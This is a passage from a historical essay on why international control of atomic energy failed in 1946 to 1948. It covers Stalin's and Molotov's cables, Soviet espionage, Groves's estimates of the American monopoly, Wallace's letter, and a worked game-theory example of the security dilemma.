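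This is the best evidence in the cables that Stalin had some real interest in control. He did not expect a foreigner to read what he wrote, and he was evidently willing to tell Molotov when he found control inconvenient. In the same paragraph he rejected permanent inspection of his army on the ground that it did not suit him, but he made no such complaint about atomic control.

Stalin had less to lose from it, however. Only the United States had bombs, so inspectors enforcing a ban would at first have spent their time checking that it had destroyed them and was not making more. They would have become a nuisance to Stalin only when his own plants began to produce explosive material. He may not have thought that far ahead, or he may have expected to deal with the problem through the rules the inspectors worked under.

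The word "control" is also ambiguous. The cable's translator notes that the Russian *kontrol'* can mean "monitoring", and chose "control" mainly because "arms control" is the usual English phrase. Baruch used the word for an Authority that would own mines and run factories. Stalin could approve permanent *kontrol'* over the atomic ban and mean a commission that occasionally visited and checked records. A second English version, from a copy in a different file, makes the same distinction. In that version, *Telegram of the President of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, Stalin (1946) says that atomic controls "may and should be permanent".

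Stalin also suggested attaching the American proposal to the Soviet one and presenting the whole as "Russian-American", rather than drafting a special Soviet point on control. This does not fit easily with the view that he simply wanted to obstruct. He left the decision to Molotov.

It is unclear which American proposal Stalin meant. He can hardly have meant the Baruch Plan, which Molotov had publicly denounced eleven days earlier, but he may have meant what the American delegates were saying about inspection in the disarmament debate. Borrowing their language would have deprived them of their best criticism. A joint label would also have put the two governments on an equal footing, and Radchenko's later book *To Run the World* (2024) argues that Soviet leaders badly wanted American recognition of that kind. Stalin could have had either motive without wanting inspectors or wanting the talks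 to fail.

Within three weeks Molotov was editing the proposal to avoid criticism. On 25 November Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Cde. Druzhkov [Stalin]*, sent Stalin a version with one commission for armaments and another for the atomic ban. His first wording showed that the armaments commission would be temporary. He suggested deleting those words because they would make the Soviet position easier to attack, and raising the matter later in the Security Council. Stalin agreed.

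Molotov was deliberately hiding a limit, but it applied only to the inspection of ordinary armaments. He described the atomic commission as permanent in private as well as in public.

### The veto and the order of priorities

The United States proposed its own draft resolution on disarmament on 30 November. In response, Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 512-515, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, told Stalin how far he would go on the veto. The *New York Herald Tribune* had explained the American position that day: a great power could use its veto while the Security Council was working out a disarmament programme, but not once the programme had become a treaty. Molotov found this acceptable. He wrote that a country that disliked a treaty could refuse to sign it, but if it signed, it should observe the treaty "precisely", and no country would use a veto in applying it.

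Read literally, this also ruled out a veto over punishment, the point Baruch cared about most. But Molotov was discussing a general treaty on armaments, which he doubted would ever exist ("if such a convention becomes a fact at all"), and he did not say who would decide whether a country had broken it. Stalin's reply did not mention the veto.

On 4 December Molotov told the Assembly's political committee that the veto would not apply to a system of control and inspection, according to a report in Papers Past. Baruch introduced his motion in the UNAEC the next day, and at the end of the month Gromyko conceded there that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work.

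Molotov's concession was smaller than it sounded. By 8 December his deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, had taken over the discussion, and the Australian delegation to the United Nations thought he was "acting under instructions to make no concessions". Vyshinsky kept repeating that the commissions would work under rules drawn up by the Security Council. Ten days later the New Zealand newspaper The Press noted in *Disarmament* (1946) that Molotov had accepted that unanimity was irrelevant to the work of control, but held that it was "necessary in adopting" the regulations.

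A great power could therefore veto the rules on which factories inspectors might visit, though it could not block an individual inspection. This was not unreasonable in itself, since any state can refuse to sign a treaty it dislikes, and the American Senate had much the same power. The danger to Washington was that Gromyko's treaty would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs within three months, and the Council might still have been arguing by then about the rules inspectors needed to begin work.

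The December cables also show which parts of the proposal mattered most to Stalin and Molotov. Molotov thought it necessary to add the two control commissions to the American draft but was prepared to drop them "as a last resort". He wanted stronger wording on banning atomic weapons and called that point "the most important for us". Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2209, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, answered on 3 December that the American draft would do as a basis and that it was necessary "to fight for" the wording on the ban, but he did not mention the control commissions.

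Stalin did warn Molotov against another addition. The Assembly's committee had decided that countries should report by 1 January on the troops they kept at home. Molotov hoped to overturn this by demanding information about all forces and armaments, to be submitted only when the Security Council was considering disarmament. Stalin thought the move "too transparent" and did not want to give "the partners an easy victory". He read these texts closely and considered how the other side would see them, much as Groves and Smith had done in their own government.

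So Stalin and Molotov considered the ban essential and control negotiable. This conclusion is tentative, because an Assembly resolution was only a recommendation, and a later treaty could still have included control even if the resolution did not. But a government that saw inspection as its protection against American cheating would have been slow to give it up, and Molotov offered to do so before the bargaining had properly started.

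On 14 December the committee unanimously adopted a resolution that contained most of his wording, so the two governments could still agree, at least on general declarations.

### The directive of 1948

The last of the eleven documents dates from two years later. In November 1948 the Soviet delegation received guidance on quotas, which would have limited how much atomic material each country could produce. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948) has the word "approved" handwritten on it, without the name of the person who approved it.

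It told the delegates to join talks about quotas, but only in an "exploratory" way that committed the Soviet Union to nothing, on the grounds that quotas made no sense before a ban on atomic weapons. Quotas would also give the British and Americans a reason to demand an international control body, which without a ban would become "a tool of the Anglo-Americans against the USSR". Someone added by hand that the British and Americans had a large quantity of bombs.

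Shils saw Gromyko's interest in quotas in August 1947 as an opening that the majority wrongly ignored. The directive suggests the opening was smaller than Shils thought, since it shows how Moscow could authorise a friendly discussion while ruling out an agreement in advance. But the directive dates from fifteen months later, during the Berlin blockade, and attitudes could have hardened in between.

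The directive also refutes, at surprising length, the view that quotas were "something constructive" for the Soviet Union or a useful weapon against the American plan. Officials do not usually argue against a position nobody holds, so perhaps a Soviet diplomat or scientist had argued for quotas, as Skobeltsyn had once argued for a more active policy, and lost.

Like the cables, the directive objects to setting up a control body before the ban. It does not show what Moscow would have thought of one set up at the same time as the ban or after it. This objection fits Gromyko's public position from 1946 onwards and suggests that his insistence on prohibition first was more than a debating point.

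### Limited interest or a respectable front

Historians can interpret this evidence about Stalin in two ways. In the first interpretation, he had a real but limited interest in control. He wanted the American bombs banned and was prepared to admit inspectors to get a ban, as long as it came first and the Security Council wrote the rules. His private remark that atomic control should be permanent and his willingness to borrow American language both support this interpretation.

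In the other interpretation, Stalin wanted to seem reasonable while Kurchatov built the bomb. Molotov's stated reason for the fifth point supports this, as do his readiness to drop the commissions and both men's efforts to avoid criticism.

Holloway cautiously leans towards the second picture. He writes in his Wilson Center essay that the cables show Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to atomic diplomacy, but that this does not mean they thought agreement "even possible or desirable". Stalin already had a crash programme and wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to attack the Baruch Plan while offering as coherent an alternative as possible.

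Vladislav Zubok and the physicist Yuri Smirnov, writing in the Cold War International History Project bulletin, describe the task Stalin set as "to liquidate the U.S. atomic monopoly" and to build an arsenal. Stalin was trying to end the monopoly both through Gromyko's treaty, which would have removed the American bombs, and through Kurchatov's project, which would have matched them.

A combination of the two pictures probably explains the cables better than either does alone. Stalin seems to have been serious about the ban, from which he could only gain, and to have treated control as a concession he might have to offer in public. It is unclear whether he would have accepted control in practice. He never had to decide, because the Americans did not offer the ban first.

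Campbell Craig and Radchenko put more weight on fear in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). They argue that Stalin was sure the Americans meant to use the bomb against his country and that nothing would have stopped him from building his own. They also argue that partial control would have protected nobody, and that the two governments were incapable of the total cooperation that real control required. The speed and expense of the Soviet project fit this account well. The cables Radchenko later obtained neither confirm nor contradict the claim about fear. In them Stalin writes about wording, tactics and advantage and never mentions an American attack, but he might not have explained any fear of the bomb to his foreign minister while discussing a draft resolution.

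Russian writers began working on the subject in the 1990s. Vladimir Batyuk published an early study of the Soviet response to the Baruch Plan in 1995, and Roland Timerbaev, a retired Soviet arms-control negotiator, published a history of Russia and nuclear non-proliferation in 1999. Timerbaev could draw on Foreign Ministry memoranda from 1954 and 1955. Such papers are useful evidence of the line Soviet diplomats took and the arguments they used among themselves. They are less useful on Stalin's own intentions, because under him the ministry carried out atomic policy but had little say in making it.

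### Gromyko's recollection

The most direct statement about Stalin's intentions comes from Gromyko, who presented the Soviet case. Some forty years later, he said he had no doubt that Stalin would have gone on to build a Soviet bomb whatever happened. He added that Stalin understood that Truman "would not give up atomic weapons" either. Holloway quotes the remark from a book that Gromyko's son Anatolii published in 2009, twenty years after his father's death.

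Gromyko had read the instructions and had dealt with Molotov constantly, so his opinion deserves some weight. He also probably did not invent the memory, because it is slightly embarrassing to him. If he was right, he had spent months using his best-known speeches to urge the world to ban a weapon that his own government was determined to build.

However, Gromyko was describing what he believed Stalin had thought four decades earlier, and he did not claim that Stalin had told him any of it. In those decades the Soviet bomb had become a source of national pride, so it was natural to credit Stalin with having seen from the start that the country needed one. Holloway warned in 1994 that Gromyko's earlier memoirs "must be treated with caution", and this remark, which reached print through Gromyko's son, calls for at least as much.

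In the second half of the remark, Gromyko linked Stalin's refusal to give up the bomb to the expectation that Truman would refuse too. Stalin may therefore have refused because he was sure Truman would, and not because he would never give up a bomb, although he would have behaved the same way in 1946 in either case. The recollection supports the view that Stalin expected to build a bomb whatever Gromyko said in New York, but it is poor evidence that no American conduct could have changed his mind.

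### What the files leave out

None of the published Soviet records shows Stalin considering whether to accept the Baruch Plan, or asking anyone what the Soviet Union would lose by accepting it. The cables in the 2020 collection start on 27 October, more than four months after Gromyko presented his treaty and three months after he rejected the American proposals, which is too late to record either decision.

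The collection also has little on the final crisis. It includes *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), in which Gromyko passed on Baruch's text two weeks before the vote, but no reply from Stalin or Molotov. An order to abstain that gave reasons would be more valuable evidence than anything now in print.

On 18 November Ambassador Smith, just back from Washington, told the deputy foreign minister Vladimir Dekanozov that he had twice discussed atomic control with Truman. He wanted to report on these talks to Stalin in person and take Stalin's views back to the President. According to Dekanozov (1946), in *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin*, Smith stressed that Truman attached great importance to the subject. Dekanozov answered that Stalin was on holiday and passed the request on. The collection contains no response. This proves very little, because the collection is a selection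 of eleven documents, although a leader looking for a deal might have been expected to show some curiosity about what Truman had said.

In 1994, Holloway reported that the Presidential Archive, which held the most important papers on foreign policy under Stalin, was still closed to foreign researchers, though officials released single documents when it suited them. He complained that seeing papers without the files around them can be "quite misleading". The Russian government has since published large volumes of documents on the bomb project, and Stalin's personal papers are partly open. In 2018, Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the new material would change some things in his book but not "the fundamental story". Researchers still have only limited access to the Presidential Archive, and the diplomacy remains much less well documented than the technical work.

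Opening more files might not show what Stalin really thought of international control. If he ever explained it, he may have done so in conversation with Molotov at a place called Chernaya Rechka, with nobody taking notes. When Molotov sent his four points to Stalin on 27 October, he said he would deal with the veto, the atomic bomb and disarmament "as we spoke about" during his stay there. The two men had settled the general line in conversation before Molotov left for New York, and the cables only filled in the details.

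## Intelligence records and the effect of Soviet spying

Historians know more about what Soviet spies sent to Moscow than about what Stalin said to Molotov. When Baruch presented the American plan in June 1946, Moscow already had a detailed description of the American bomb, and newspapers had been reporting on Soviet spies in Canada for four months. The spying could have harmed the negotiations by giving Moscow, without a deal, the information that Washington was offering as part of one. It also hastened the end of the American atomic monopoly, and news of it may have turned Americans against an agreement.

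### The records of Soviet espionage

The earliest records come from Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk for Colonel Nikolai Zabotin, the Soviet military attaché in Ottawa. On the night of 5 September 1945 Gouzenko left the embassy with more than a hundred documents, including telegrams he had enciphered or deciphered himself. Taschereau and Kellock, the two Canadian judges who questioned him the following year, thought him a very informative witness. But he could reach the papers of only one network, Zabotin's, which belonged to military intelligence. The judges wrote in *The Report of the Royal Commission* that several others seemed to operate alongside it. The Soviet political police ran one of them from the same embassy, and Gouzenko said it was larger and had been there much longer. His papers are good evidence about Zabotin's agents, but a person's absence from them does not prove innocence.

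Venona was the American codebreakers' name for their work on Soviet intelligence telegrams, most of them from the 1940s. The American government published about 3,000 decrypted telegrams from 1995 onwards. They are unusually trustworthy because their writers did not expect outsiders to read them, but the codebreakers recovered many only in part. The telegrams also use cover names, so historians sometimes have to infer who an agent was. They show what Moscow had learned. Meredith Gardner, one of the codebreakers, first read a telegram about the bomb project on 20 December 1946, ten days before the UNAEC's vote, so Venona cannot have influenced the American offer.

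Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist who had once worked for the KGB, took notes in its archives in the 1990s for a book that Russian intelligence had approved. His notebooks run to more than a thousand pages and often give the real names behind the cover names. They agree well with Venona where the two overlap. But Vassiliev copied by hand from files that officials had chosen for him, and independent researchers cannot check his notes against the originals.

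The KGB also gave a Russian history institute about 300 pages of its documents on atomic espionage. According to the Cold War International History Project, the documents include memoranda in which Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, assessed the stolen material. These memoranda are the best evidence of how useful the spying was, since Kurchatov had to build something with the material. They also show that he knew in detail what the Americans were doing, which corrects an earlier biography that had praised his scientific intuition.

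The memoirs of Soviet intelligence officers are less reliable. Pavel Sudoplatov, who had run a department handling atomic intelligence, claimed that Niels Bohr passed secrets to Moscow. The original report on the Soviet approach to Bohr in 1945, which later came to light, shows that his answers contained little that the Americans had not already published.

### What Moscow had by mid-1946

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, was probably the most valuable of the atomic spies. He joined Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, in 1944, and the next year he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, the type the Americans dropped on Nagasaki. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, used a report based on Fuchs's information as the starting point for the first Soviet bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos who was nineteen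 when he first approached the Soviets, separately told them about the same type of bomb, which gave Moscow a way to check Fuchs's information.

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the atomic laboratory in Montreal, gave Zabotin's officers a report and tiny samples of uranium. Of the three, only he appeared in Gouzenko's papers. Molinaro (2017) used declassified British files in *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help* to show how officials judged the damage. Guy Liddell of MI5, the British security service, thought Nunn May was more valuable to Moscow as a possible future adviser than for any top secrets he had betrayed. The British did not identify Fuchs as a spy until 1949, and officials who knew only about Nunn May could easily conclude that the Soviets had learned rather little.

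The American government itself published some of what Moscow wanted. Within a week of Hiroshima, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the physicist Henry Smyth, soon known as the Smyth Report. The report described the reactors and uranium separation methods the Americans had used, but left out the design of the bomb. A Soviet planner could learn from it which expensive industrial methods had worked. According to TIME, 30,000 copies were available to Russian readers. When the Canadian spy story broke, Moscow replied that its attaché, Zabotin, had obtained nothing beyond what was in published works such as Smyth's. That may have been a fair description of much of what Zabotin obtained, but not of what Fuchs had sent.

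Historians generally think that spying saved the Soviet project one to three years. Holloway, for example, thought that without it Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949. This seems reasonable, because in September 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design, although by then they had also learned from their first test.

Spying saved only limited time because other parts of the work took longer than the design. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, names the shortage of uranium, ruined heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy as the main causes of delay. Fuchs's description was of limited use until the Soviet Union could make plutonium in quantity, and its first production reactor did not start until June 1948.

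### How much American information was still worth

The Americans planned to disclose the design of the bomb last, but the Soviet Union already had it by mid-1946. The first release of information, which Acheson's committee thought might save another country up to a year, would presumably have saved the Soviet Union less time, because its scientists already had the Smyth Report and the reports from Fuchs.

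The Americans could still have offered practical knowledge of how to build and run the plants, which the Soviet project badly needed. But they planned to give that knowledge to the international Authority, so Stalin would not have gained help for Kurchatov by agreeing.

Moscow also had little reason to expect such help. On 8 October 1945 Truman said publicly that the United States would not share its methods of producing atomic bombs, and by the next day TASS, the Soviet news agency, was relaying American comment on the statement. Stalin and Molotov cared most about the ban on atomic weapons, so the Americans' main bargaining asset was their bombs, which they still had after Soviet spies stole the design.

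Spying may have mattered more for the confidence it gave Soviet leaders. They had a design that the Americans had already tested, so they could be fairly sure that their own bomb would work once they had the plutonium. A government in that position has less reason to make concessions to get an agreement. This is a plausible inference, but no published document shows that Stalin reasoned this way.

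### Groves's estimates and the length of the monopoly

The Americans did not know how soon the monopoly would end, and General Groves, who was expected to know best, was badly wrong. In the autumn of 1945 he gave three different estimates, which Gordin collected:

- In September he told a meeting at the War Department that a major Soviet effort would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems. He also gave a figure of seven to ten years for a programme run at a normal peacetime pace.
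- In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need between five and twenty years, depending on how hard it tried and how little it cared about secrecy.
- In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need fifteen to twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy, and "more likely the latter".

Americans heard shorter estimates than Groves's despite secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might take six years to build a bomb, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz published an estimate of five. Senator Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that the Soviets might need only two years, though by April he had moved to five. But secrecy made it very hard for anyone to show why Groves was wrong.

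Groves was relying partly on the secret that an organisation he controlled had obtained 97 per cent of the world's known uranium supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. He had good reason to think that a shortage would slow the Soviet Union, and it did. But uranium had had few uses before the war, so prospectors had hardly looked for it, and it later turned out to be fairly plentiful. A geologist could have warned that more uranium might be found if Groves had been free to explain his reasoning.

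Zaidi and Dafoe report that Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Szilard believed in 1944 and early 1945 that the Soviet Union could find high-grade ore and build a bomb fairly quickly. The Manhattan Project's rules against sharing information across its divisions stifled attempts to challenge Groves's view. After the war, Groves had special authority with the public because listeners assumed that his access to secrets meant he knew something his critics did not.

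The same secrecy confused the armed forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Groves would not show them the intelligence he held. In January 1946 their planners drew up an attack on seventeen Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, though the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

Nobody else had the information to correct him. Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, found that at the end of April 1946 the American agencies were only beginning to pool what they knew about the Soviet Union, under a plan that the new Central Intelligence Group drew up. The group had no budget or staff of its own. Gordin adds that the Americans had no agents inside the Soviet Union.

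Nancy Gallagher raised a less innocent explanation in *Book Review Roundtable*, where she, Jackson and colleagues discussed Houghton's later book. She wrote that one could argue that people like Groves manufactured and maintained the faulty consensus because it helped their case for competing with the Soviets. Groves did prefer competition, and his estimates grew longer as the autumn went on. But he also had honest reasons for them. He had built an atomic industry himself, knew how hard it was, and had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. He was right about most of the obstacles but, in Gordin's view, underestimated what Stalin could force a poor and exhausted country to do.

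Groves also seems to have left Soviet spying out of his estimates, although he knew more about it than most. That omission explains only a small part of his error. In November he estimated that the first Soviet bomb would come between 1960 and 1965, which was at least eleven years too late. If Holloway is right, the Soviet project would have taken two or three years longer without spies, and Groves's estimate would still have been at least eight years too late.

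The error may have made the Americans less willing to bargain. It probably made the slow timetable that Groves gave Baruch's delegation in August 1946 seem safe. Truman may have been even more complacent. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, he thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

However, Acheson's committee had worked with a much shorter estimate, and the Joint Chiefs wanted quick action on control even though they accepted the longer one. The long estimates probably encouraged delay, but a correct one would not necessarily have led to a more generous American offer. Officials who knew that Stalin was three years from a bomb would have had good reason to hurry, but if they had also known about Fuchs, they would have trusted Soviet promises even less and might have insisted on stricter inspection.

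### What Truman knew when he chose Baruch

Truman had known about the Canadian spy ring for six months when he appointed Baruch in March 1946. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, sent him an urgent message about Gouzenko on 12 September 1945. According to CrimeReads, the message included Gouzenko's claim that Stalin had made the atomic bomb the "Number One Project of Soviet espionage". Molinaro records that Mackenzie King, the Canadian Prime Minister, discussed the case with Truman on 1 October. Truman agreed only that the United States, Britain and Canada should act together.

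Truman, King and the British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, knew about Gouzenko when they called for a United Nations commission in November. The Soviet government also knew, because Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside British intelligence, handled the Soviet file. The American and Soviet governments therefore both knew about the spying when Byrnes went to Moscow in December to propose the commission, and they still reached an agreement.

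Truman started negotiations even though he privately knew about the spying. If the spying affected his choice of Baruch, it was probably because the public and Congress had found out about it by then.

The columnist Drew Pearson broke the story of the Soviet spying at the beginning of February 1946, and King's government set up the judges' inquiry on 5 February. On 15 February the police detained the first suspects and King made a public statement. King did not name the country involved, but Pearson did in *Russia is named principal in atomic bomb intrigue*. Truman chose Baruch about a month later.

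### The dispute over the February revelations

Craig and Radchenko consider the scandal decisive. They argue, according to Bischof's review of their book, *The Nuclear Age* (2010), that Truman could no longer seriously propose to share atomic knowledge with the Soviets once Americans knew they had been spying on the bomb project. In their view, he appointed Baruch to let the idea die, and the plan Baruch presented was never a serious proposal. Katherine Sibley also gives the discovery of the spying a good deal of weight in *Red Spies in America* (2004). But she stresses that American officials had known about Soviet interest in the bomb project since 1943, so her evidence shows that they could know about the spying and still favour negotiation.

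Herken gives the scandal much less weight. He describes it in some detail and suspects Groves of feeding the story to the press, but he explains American policy mainly by the belief that the monopoly would last.

Craig and Radchenko suspect that Hoover leaked the spy story to stop international control. Bischof's summary links the leak to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, but Pearson broke the story about six weeks before Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes. Hoover could still have been trying to stop international control in general.

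Molinaro thinks the British were more likely to be behind the leak. They wanted Canada to detain and interrogate suspects, partly to get evidence against Nunn May, and they hoped to draw attention away from the fact that the most important spy was a British scientist. King resisted because he feared that publicity would damage the coming talks on atomic control. In October 1945 an MI5 memorandum considered "an inspired but unofficial leakage to the press". In December Malcolm MacDonald, the British High Commissioner in Ottawa, wrote that perhaps only a press leak or more alarming revelations would move King.

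This is good evidence of motive, but it does not show who spoke to Pearson. In January 1946 a British intelligence officer reported that Pearson already knew the story and had probably got it from Hoover. If the British were responsible, their main aims had little to do with Baruch or Acheson. They knew the diplomatic risk, since William Stephenson, their intelligence chief in New York, had warned that publicity would probably "destroy all prospects of better relations with the Russians".

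Whoever leaked the story, it clearly had some effect in the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe report that it increased support for a bill to put atomic energy under military control. Scientists also became less outspoken in favour of international control, because they heard rumours that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues. The Daily Beast's *The Spy Who Started the Cold War* quotes the historian Amy Knight, who wrote that the affair connected communists at home with Soviet espionage "in many minds".

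The spying had its clearest effect on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress kept the programme in civilian hands, but in the weeks after news of the spying broke, a Senate committee replaced a section on the "dissemination" of information with one on its "control". This made it harder for the government to offer scientific exchanges as a gesture of goodwill, though it did not rule out a treaty.

It is harder to show that the scandal turned the country against an agreement it would otherwise have supported. Most Americans already opposed sharing the secret in September 1945. In October only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council, although 67 per cent liked the idea of the powers agreeing never to use the bomb. In December Senator Vandenberg and several colleagues protested to Truman that Byrnes might give away atomic information in Moscow before there were any safeguards. Even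 if Gouzenko had not defected, Truman would have needed a negotiator whom conservative senators trusted.

The scandal probably made that need more urgent and may have helped Baruch get the job, but it did not make the government abandon its plans. Acheson's committee completed its report a month after the arrests, and the State Department published it before the end of March. Taschereau and Kellock dated their report 27 June, after Baruch had made his offer, which still included the international Authority.

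The terms Moscow disliked most, international ownership and punishments without a veto, also do not seem to have come from the scandal, since the men who wrote them gave reasons that did not involve spies. The news from Canada gave Americans another reason to distrust a treaty that relied on promises, but the men who wrote the plan had already decided not to rely on promises.

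## Strategic theory and the problem of mutual fear

Baruch's team would not rely on Soviet promises, and Stalin had little reason to rely on American ones. The post-revisionist account of the failure starts from this mutual distrust. It grants that both governments may have preferred international control to an arms race, and still predicts that they would fail to agree:

1. Neither government could safely cooperate unless it was confident that the other would not cheat or back out halfway.
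2. To gain that confidence, Washington needed foreign inspectors at work in the Soviet Union before it gave up its bombs.
3. Moscow needed the Americans to give up their bombs before it opened its territory to foreigners.
4. Each government therefore asked for an assurance that the other could not safely give.

Historians who accept this argument can explain the failure without showing that Baruch or Stalin acted in bad faith. But they must show that the two needs conflicted, and that both governments would have kept an agreement if they had felt safe in it. They have much better evidence for the conflict than for what Stalin would have done.

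### The security dilemma in 1946

Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, traces it to the lack of any authority above states that can enforce their agreements. A state that arms to protect itself usually becomes more able to threaten others, even if it doesn't mean to. The others arm in response and come to see the first state as hostile. Good intentions don't solve the problem, because a state can't be sure that a rival that is friendly now will stay friendly, and it can't guarantee its own future conduct.

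Truman could not have given such a guarantee even if he had wanted to. The Senate might have rejected the treaty, and a later president might have stopped carrying it out after the Soviet Union opened its mines to inspectors.

Melvyn Leffler applied the idea to the Truman administration in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992). He argued that neither government set out to harm the other in 1945, but each alarmed the other by taking steps for its own safety, and neither understood the other's alarm. The Americans feared that hunger and unrest would bring communists to power in Western Europe; they did not expect the Red Army to invade. Jervis agrees with Leffler that their sense of danger depended at least as much on conditions in Western Europe as on Soviet actions. If so, no Soviet concession on atomic inspection could have removed all of the American fear.

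Leffler's critics disagree about whether he was too kind to the Americans or to the Soviets. Jervis cites Robert Buzzanco, who objected to Leffler's habit of asking whether American fears were reasonable, and Marc Trachtenberg, who thought Leffler understated the Soviet threat.

John Lewis Gaddis's early work fits the argument less neatly. His 1972 book emphasizes quarrels between the parties and between Congress and the President, and Jervis lists it among the alternatives to the security dilemma. Gaddis gave Stalin the larger share of the blame partly because he thought Stalin, who faced no voters, had more freedom to compromise than Truman. In the atomic talks, though, domestic politics and fear pushed American policy in the same direction. Even a negotiator who fully understood Soviet fears would have had to satisfy Connally and Vandenberg, the senators who insisted on stages.

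### Wallace and the Soviet Union's "only two cards"

On 23 July 1946, while the talks were still going on, Henry Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce, described the dilemma to Truman in a long letter about how American conduct since the defeat of Japan must look from abroad. He mentioned the thirteen billion dollars for the armed services, the bomb tests at Bikini, the new long-range bombers and the search for air bases across half the globe. "How would it look to us", he asked, "if Russia had the atomic bomb and we did not"?

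Wallace objected to Baruch's stages for the same reason. The Soviet Union, he wrote, had "only two cards" to bargain with: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to show both cards at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and would decide later whether to go on with the game.

Wallace was right about the order of the steps. The uranium survey was to come early, and in his speech, published by Atomic Archive, Baruch also wanted the Authority to bring the deposits "under its dominion". The United States would make most of its disclosures only after governments had ratified the treaty, and would give up its bombs only once the whole system was working.

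Wallace was less fair about who would control the pace. Baruch said that the Authority's charter should either fix the stages or set out how to move between them, so Washington would not have been free to look at the Soviet cards and then decide. Wallace's description is closer to what General Ridgway privately wanted a month later. Still, a written timetable would have reassured Moscow only a little, because nobody could have forced the one country with atomic bombs to keep to it.

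Both Soviet cards were also weaker than Wallace knew. The Soviet Union had no working reactor in the summer of 1946 and was short of uranium. That gave it more reason to hide the state of its program and its uranium supply, since the Americans had to allow for the possibility that it was doing better.

Wallace wanted a treaty that set out "a definite sequence of events". According to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a September 1946 press report, he also thought the veto was irrelevant to atomic energy and that Baruch should never have raised it. He accepted that Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up in atomic weapons, but he wanted to try for an agreement while the United States had by far the stronger bargaining position. This is a large concession, because if Moscow did prefer to stall, a better sequence would not have changed its answer.

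Truman had asked for the letter, but it did not impress him. In a diary entry of 17 September, published by the Truman Library (1946), he recalled telling his staff that he had received "a great political document" from Wallace. He passed it to Byrnes. The letter became public on 18 September, and Truman dismissed Wallace on 20 September.

Wallace's letter shows that the White House had heard the argument about Soviet fears by July 1946, so Truman could not later claim that nobody had thought of it. The letter is not evidence of what those fears actually were, because Wallace had no better information about the Kremlin than anyone else in Washington and was working out what he would have felt in Stalin's place.

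### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the order of the stages could decide the result. The numbers are invented, and another set would give different thresholds. Suppose each government must choose between cooperating with control and racing in secret, without knowing what the other will choose. A government that prefers control might value the four possible outcomes like this:

- Both governments cooperate: 3
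- It cheats while the other cooperates: 2
- Both race: 1
- It cooperates while the other cheats: −10

This government does not want to cheat a partner who cooperates, because its payoff is 3 from mutual cooperation and only 2 from cheating. It may still race, because cooperating while the other side cheats would be disastrous.

Let *p* be the probability, in this government's opinion, that the other is trustworthy, meaning that it also prefers control and will cooperate. The average value of each choice is then:

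- Cooperating: 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 10
- Racing: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = *p* + 1

Cooperating is better only if 13*p* − 10 is greater than *p* + 1, so *p* must be above 11/12, or about 92 per cent. A government that wanted control and was 90 per cent sure that its rival wanted it too would still race.

Stages can lower this threshold by limiting what a government loses if the other side cheats. If the loss falls from −10 to −2, cooperating is worth 5*p* − 2, and *p* only has to exceed 3/4. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued more generally that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would harm them less. They are also more likely to cooperate when the alternative is worse. With the original loss of −10, if an arms race were worth −3 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 11/12 to 7/8. The scientists who warned the public about an atomic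 arms race were, in effect, trying to lower the threshold this way.

Baruch's stages limited the American loss. If the Soviet Union had cheated early, the United States would have given away some information but kept its bombs and plants. We can put its loss at −2.

The same stages did little to limit the Soviet loss. The Soviet Union might have let in the surveyors, revealed the state of its research and begun to hand over its mines, only for the Americans to find a reason to keep their bombs. It would then have faced an armed rival that knew far more about it than before, and it would have lost time on its own bomb. Its possible loss therefore stays at about −10.

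Suppose that both governments sincerely want control and that each thinks the other 80 per cent likely to be trustworthy. Under Baruch's stages, Washington needs to be 75 per cent confident and is willing to go ahead, but Moscow needs to be 92 per cent confident and refuses. Each government proposed the order of steps that protected itself, so Gromyko's treaty would have reversed the problem. The Americans might have had to destroy their bombs before any inspector had started work, which would have put Washington at great risk and Moscow at little.

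An order of steps that split the risk more evenly might have satisfied both governments. If each had faced a possible loss of −2.5, each would have needed to be about 78 per cent sure of the other, so two governments that were 80 per cent sure would have cooperated. Washington would have had to accept only slightly more risk than under its own plan.

Real negotiators could not adjust the losses so neatly. They could have arranged for the United States to give up its bombs in batches as inspection spread, but secrets are harder to hand over gradually and cannot be taken back. Once American geologists had seen the Soviet uranium deposits, they would have kept that knowledge even if the treaty failed. The Americans could not have taken back their own disclosures either, which is one reason they wanted to disclose the design of the bomb last.

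### When inspection is itself a danger

Even with the best order of stages, inspectors might have seen more than they came to check. An inspector who visits a factory to look for forbidden work also learns where the factory is, what else it makes and how well it is defended.

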